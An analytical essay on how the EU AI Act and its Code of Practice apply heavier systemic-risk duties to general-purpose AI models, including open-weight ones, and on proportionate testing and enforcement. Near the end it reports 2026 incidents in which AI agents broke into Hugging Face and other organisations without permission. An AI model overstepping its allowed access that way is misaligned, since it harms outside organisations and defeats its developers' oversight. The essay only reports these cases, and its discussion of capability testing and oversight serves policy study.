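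Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing technology. On this view, holding back a European model achieves little if people can download an equally capable Chinese one. This is a serious argument against banning a release but a much weaker one against testing, because a provider cannot know that its model adds little risk until it has compared the model with existing technology.

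Another objection is that the heavier duties fall on developers who earn little from their models and do not control how people use them. The point about earnings is easy to overstate. At an assumed 4 × 10^14 operations per second and $2 an hour for each chip, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A developer that can pay for such a run can pay for some tests, although a non-profit working on donated computing time might not be able to. The lack of control is the better objection, though it is stronger for some duties than for others.

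### Which duties survive release?

Open release leaves the evaluation duty intact, because the provider still has the weights and can test them as new methods appear. This matters because the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats evaluation as part of the whole life of a model. However, an open developer has to find a problem before publication for the finding to do much good, while the maker of a closed model can still fix it after release. A sensible evaluation of an open model should therefore include attempts to remove its safeguards, since users will try this too.

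Mistral's release of Large 4 shows that open developers can test in stages. The company offered the model through its own service from 6 October 2026. Before publishing the weights on 29 October, it had security firms, vetted partners and state authorities attack the model with moderation reduced.

Open release interferes most with the duty to mitigate risks. A closed provider can filter requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. Before release, an open provider can filter dangerous material out of the training data, delay the release or decide against it. After release, it can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch. The old version is also not especially difficult to run. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that a compressed version of Large 4 needs only four Nvidia chips.

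One of the Commission's reasons for the one-third rule is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification by others will change the risk. It follows fairly naturally, though the guidelines do not state it, that the original provider should anticipate smaller changes, including the removal of safeguards. This is a heavy demand on an open developer. It is proportionate if it means testing the effects of obvious modifications and considering the results when deciding whether to publish, but it would be excessive if the developer had to guarantee how every altered copy behaves.

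Incident reporting is patchy for open-source models because the provider has no logs from copies on other people's computers. It can offer an address for complaints, follow the press and security forums, and ask companies that host the model to pass on what they see. Article 55 requires the provider to report "relevant information" about serious incidents, and it can meet that duty if the AI Office does not expect information it has no way to obtain.

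The cybersecurity duty largely ends when a model's parameters are published, because guarding a file that anyone may download is pointless. The Code therefore requires providers to protect the parameters only until they are public. Until then, the duty makes sense for open developers too, since a thief could otherwise release the model before its tests were finished. After publication, the provider still has unreleased models to protect.

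### The strongest open-weight models in late 2026

These questions matter more as open models catch up with closed ones in capability. In early 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Large 4 scored 41%, just ahead of GLM-5.3, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

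A short lag between closed and open models supports applying the heavier duties to open models too. If a dangerous ability appears in a closed model and then in a free download a few months later, rules that bind only closed providers provide protection only for those months, and it is hard to call such different treatment of the same danger consistent. But open providers can also use the lag to argue that their models should leave the systemic-risk tier, because they trail the most advanced ones.

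It is not publicly known whether Large 4 is in the tier, and Mistral does not appear to have disclosed the model's total training compute. Mistral's legal pages classify its predecessor, Large 3, as a "General Purpose AI Model" and do not mention systemic risk. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that training took roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. To pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in that time, each chip would have had to average about 5 × 10^14 operations per second, around a fifth of its theoretical peak in the usual 16-bit format. That rate is ordinary for a large training run, so Large 4 could have passed the threshold, but its actual rate is not public.

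The systemic-risk status of Large 4's Chinese rivals, such as GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also depends on their training compute or on a designation, not on capability scores. It should count as unknown unless the provider or the Commission confirms it.

Before the release, Mistral planned to publish Large 4 under a custom licence. If the model is a systemic-risk model, Mistral must write the two sets of documentation and meet the duties of Article 55 under any licence. Otherwise, whether it must write the documentation depends on the licence's terms.

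## Are the heavier duties proportionate as the Code of Practice applies them?

Article 55 leaves so much open that a provider's actual burden depends largely on how the Code fills in the details. The Act requires the Code to consider both the risk and the provider. Under Article 56(2)(d), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a code's measures for managing systemic risks must be "proportionate to the risks" and take their severity and probability into account. Under Recital 109, compliance should suit the provider's type and size, and smaller companies should have simpler ways to comply that do not cost too much. These two standards conflict when a small company builds a dangerous model.

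Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with comments from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signing reduces a provider's paperwork and gives it more legal certainty. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The AI Office will probably compare those means with the Code, so the Code's proportionality also matters to companies that have not signed it.

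### How the Code scales effort to risk

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states as a general rule in recital (c) that the degree of scrutiny, especially the detail of documentation and reporting, should match the systemic risk at each point in a model's life. Providers need not repeat assessments that are still valid. Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle for risks where the available data do not yet allow a full assessment.

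Other parts of the chapter are stricter. Under recital (a), providers are expected in many cases to use at least the state of the art, unless they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with something simpler. The glossary defines "appropriate", a word that qualifies many of the measures, as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This covers two of the three steps of proportionality but omits balancing, which has to come from recital (c) and the Act.

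Under Measure 1.2, providers must run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout development. They choose the trigger points themselves, for example each time training compute passes a certain amount. Worrying results lead to broader or deeper assessment. Providers must also carry out a full assessment before release, and another if something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or the model gaining access to new tools.

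In a full assessment, the provider identifies the model's systemic risks, which always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It analyses each risk, partly by testing the model, and compares the results with limits it set in advance. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers they anticipate. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators must normally test the model too.

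A good result on the light tests alone does not exempt a new model from the full assessment. The main relief is for "similarly safe or safer" models. To qualify for a given risk, a model must score no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially add to the risk. The provider must also not foresee any materially different way for harm to occur, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. If these conditions are met, the provider can skip external evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider also need not update its report to the AI Office every six months.

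This relief is sensible for a company that releases a cheaper version of its own model. A newcomer benefits less, because it has no earlier model and would need enough information about another company's model, including its parameters, to assess it fully. It therefore cannot use a rival's closed model as a reference, and published weights alone may not be enough. The relief also has a generous starting point, since a model released before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, provided there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

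The security rules have a simpler exemption. A provider does not have to apply the Code's protections against theft to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, since a thief could download the better model instead. This exemption helps newcomers as much as established companies and is probably the most clearly proportionate rule in the chapter.

### Easier terms for small providers

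Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps may give less detail in their reports, as far as their size and capacity require, and can ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. They must still do the evaluations, which is right if the danger comes from the model. But company size is a poor measure of resources here. The EU's usual definition of a medium-sized company requires fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. An AI laboratory with 100 staff, no sales and a billion euros from investors could meet this definition.

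Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, also has easier terms for smaller companies. It sets out four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. A large signatory can satisfy the measure by, among other things, giving oversight to a board committee and the supporting role to an executive who does not also run research or product development. In a smaller company, one board member can do the overseeing, and the text does not repeat the restriction on the supporting executive's other duties.

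The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, examines how to interpret this commitment and what providers should do first. It interprets the measures in light of their wording, context and purpose, and of general principles of EU law, especially proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has practical effect). It then uses the results and practice in other safety-critical industries to set priorities and draw up a checklist.

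The two principles can conflict. In a start-up of 60 people, for example, the head of product might also monitor systemic risk. Proportionality favours accepting this, because another executive would be expensive. *Effet utile* counts against it if nobody in the company is free to object to a launch. A reasonable compromise would let the head of product keep both jobs but give somebody else direct access to the board.

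### What changed between the drafts and the final text

Proportionality was a concern throughout the drafting. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said they had focused on clarifications, essential details and "refining our approach to proportionality". But that draft ran to 66 pages, up from 36 in the first. The third draft had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models and a 61-page safety section. The final safety chapter has ten commitments and 40 pages, although a shorter text can require as much work.

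In early 2025, industry lobbyists asked that providers have to update their reports only when a model's risk had changed substantially. The final Code partly grants this request. It keeps six-monthly updates for a provider's most capable models, but waives them if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month. Lobbyists also objected to giving outside evaluators engineering support, computing budgets and wide access. The Code still requires adequate resources and access, but a provider can proceed without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

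Some members of the European Parliament thought the concessions went too far. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a group including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on risk assessment and mitigation. They also complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted on the changes.

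### A method for deciding how much testing is enough

The Code calls for appropriate evaluations but gives no procedure for choosing between a cheap test and a better one. Carlos Mougan, Lauritz Morlock and colleagues propose one in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, published in *Science* in February 2026. Some of them work at the AI Office, others at the Commission's research centre or outside the EU institutions. They wrote in a personal capacity, and according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), the paper does not commit the AI Office.

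The method treats an evaluation as a purchase of information about a risk. To be suitable, an evaluation must provide a minimum amount, which depends on four criteria:

- **Realistic:** it reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and messy system configurations.
- **Sensitive:** it can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that every model fails.
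- **Specific:** it measures something that matters to the risk in question, such as a step in an attack.
- **Rigorous:** it follows measurement science and gives valid, reliable results.

The necessity step compares evaluations with each other. If I(e) is the information that evaluation e provides and B(e) is its burden, then e is necessary when there is no alternative e′ for which

I(e′) ≥ I(e) and B(e′) < B(e)

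The burden of a test includes the money, computing power and staff time needed to develop and run it. It also includes how intrusive the test is, for example whether it requires access to sensitive parts of the model.

Suppose test A takes 10 days and scores 40 for information, test B takes 30 days and scores 70, and test C takes 50 days and scores 65. C is unnecessary because B gives the regulator more information in less time. A and B both pass the necessity test, since no quicker test provides as much information as either. At the balancing stage, the choice between them depends on the model's risk and the provider's capacity. B would suit a model with worrying early results, and A might be enough for a weak model.

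Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that real evaluations do not have a single score. If C were more realistic than B but less rigorous, neither would clearly be better, and both could count as necessary. When a regulator cares about more kinds of information, this step eliminates fewer tests and the outcome depends more on balancing.

On balancing, the paper recommends starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. A model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed at the real one. As a precaution, testing continues until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. This approach resembles Measure 1.2, but the Code's full assessment before release limits how much work can be saved when a model fails an early test.

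### Three tests of hacking ability

The paper applies the method to the case of a malicious user who wants a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three evaluations, all of which could be suitable.

HonestCyberEval shows the model pieces of code that contain artificially inserted flaws. It is cheap to set up and run, but real attackers are not handed the flawed code, so success is only a weak sign of danger, though failure is informative. BountyBench is closer to the work of security professionals and covers more stages of an attack, so it can show where a model gets stuck, but the evaluator must set up and coordinate several systems. CyberGym uses a larger and more varied set of flaws, which makes its results more reliable, and appears to cost the most. Each method can provide information that the other two cannot provide more cheaply, so all three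 pass the necessity step. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first and the others only if there were signs of higher risk.

The extra money buys a larger test, which gives a more precise score. BountyBench has 40 bounties, and CyberGym has 1,507 vulnerabilities. If the tasks are independent, the standard error for a model that solves half of them is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), or about 8 percentage points with 40 tasks and 1.3 with 1,507. CyberGym is therefore about six times as precise, with about 38 times as many tasks. The extra precision is worthwhile if a few points could change the decision to release a model, but wasteful if the model solves almost nothing.

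Cybersecurity tests do not stay sensitive for long. When CyberGym was first published in June 2025, the best system reproduced 11.9% of its vulnerabilities. In April 2026, two months after the *Science* paper, Anthropic reported 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. The test could still distinguish between strong models at that level, but it had little room to measure further improvement, and stronger models have appeared since. HonestCyberEval was probably already too easy for the leading models, because OpenAI's o1-preview had solved about 65% of its tasks in 2024. On BountyBench, the best agents of 2025 fixed 90% of the flaws when told about them but found only 12.5% unaided, so its patching tasks lost sensitivity before its detection tasks did.

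By the paper's criterion, HonestCyberEval is hardly suitable for a frontier model any more, since everyone knows in advance that the model will pass. It can still clear a much weaker model with little effort. Its declining usefulness for frontier models also supports the Code's decision to require state-of-the-art evaluations without naming particular tests, even though the vaguer wording gives companies less certainty.

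The method does not set the minimum amount of information, define when two tests are equally informative, or specify how much burden a given gain in information justifies. Mougan and colleagues list these gaps as research problems and call the final choice a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". Under the Code, providers make many of these judgments first, including how much risk is acceptable. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that providers do not have to disclose such choices as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating them. The objection has more force regarding what the public can see than what the AI Office can see, because the Office receives a detailed justification from each signatory and can ask for records of the signatory's key decisions. A taxonomy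 would be a mild measure that makes providers' choices easier to compare.

### The complaint that the duties are excessive

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. That month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations, including those for GPAI models. The technology lobby CCIA Europe also called the Code too prescriptive and wanted more time, Andrews reports, though it conceded that the safety measures had become more streamlined. Companies did have little time to prepare, because the Code was due in May but came out only three weeks before the duties applied, although the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

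The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral, which had just asked for the pause. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the heavier duties, and criticised the rest of the Code, especially on copyright.

These signatures are decent evidence that large developers can accept the Code, but weaker evidence that it is proportionate. Companies also sign to avoid closer questioning by the AI Office, and the largest ones may not mind rules that cost their smaller rivals more.

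CSET (2025), a Georgetown University think tank, found that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". CSET sees this as an improvement, because few companies had defined an acceptable level of risk and fewer than half of those in one review reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. Industry could cite the same finding as proof that the duties are excessive, but current practice is a poor benchmark for what is necessary if it leaves out important tests.

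Another complaint concerns scope. According to the think tank interface, the Code's drafters expected it to apply to 5 to 15 providers at a time, while the compute threshold caught about 33 models in 2025. But the first figure counts providers, not models, so ten providers with three models each would fit both. The Code also allows a joint report for models whose assessments depend on each other.

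A rough calculation suggests that cost could become a problem just above the compute threshold. The relative burden is greatest there, though those models are the least likely to be at the frontier. If five people spend 20 business days on each of the four mandatory risks, testing takes 400 working days and costs about $550,000 at $300,000 per person per year. That adds 4% to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run, which is about $14 million under the assumptions used earlier for open models. If security, outside evaluators, monitoring and reporting raised the bill tenfold, it would equal 39% of the cost of that run but only 5.5% of a $100 million one. These staffing and salary figures are guesses, and a careful company would pay for much of the security anyway. The Code's relief for similarly safe models is most needed just above the threshold, but that is also where a newcomer has the most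 trouble using it.

Delay may be a greater burden on a leading company than testing, since a few weeks is a long time in a market where new models arrive every month or two. The Code allows a provider acting in good faith to submit its full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one without delay, but the provider may not postpone the assessment itself.

### The complaint that the regime is too weak

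Critics on the other side doubt that the AI Office, with its 36-person evaluation unit, can check what providers tell it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act relies too heavily on self-regulation, divides enforcement between authorities and leaves them without the resources to supervise agents (AI systems that act with little human oversight). They also argue that the Act assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable after release. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a new assessment when a model gains new tools or uses, but it relies on the provider to notice the change.

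The public gets even less information. Providers must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they need not publish any for similarly safe models. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny. Summarising an existing report takes little extra work, so proportionality is a weak argument for keeping the summary private, except where the details are commercially sensitive or would help attackers.

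Weak enforcement can undermine proportionality, even though a company cannot usually complain that a law burdens it too little. If only conscientious companies obey a duty, it burdens them without achieving much of its aim.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that GPAI providers received requests titled "Simple request for information", with additional questions on Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models. Starting with documents is proportionate, and a small office can send the same questions to many companies. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, which would be far more intrusive. To justify that as necessary, the EU would have to show that requests and occasional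 evaluations do not reveal enough.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 are testing the heavier duties in practice. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's newer models got into three other organisations without permission. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent the requests after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

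*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, but the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. The Code also covers development before release, and it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, which it did, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future.

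The Commission's reading serves the Act's aim better, because a model that attacks other companies during a test does the same damage as one already on sale. It also adds little burden, since the developer has to investigate such a breach anyway. But proportionality cannot extend the Act to cases its text excludes. If the exclusion covers these tests, the AI Office cannot fine a company for failing to report them, whatever the company promised when it signed the Code.
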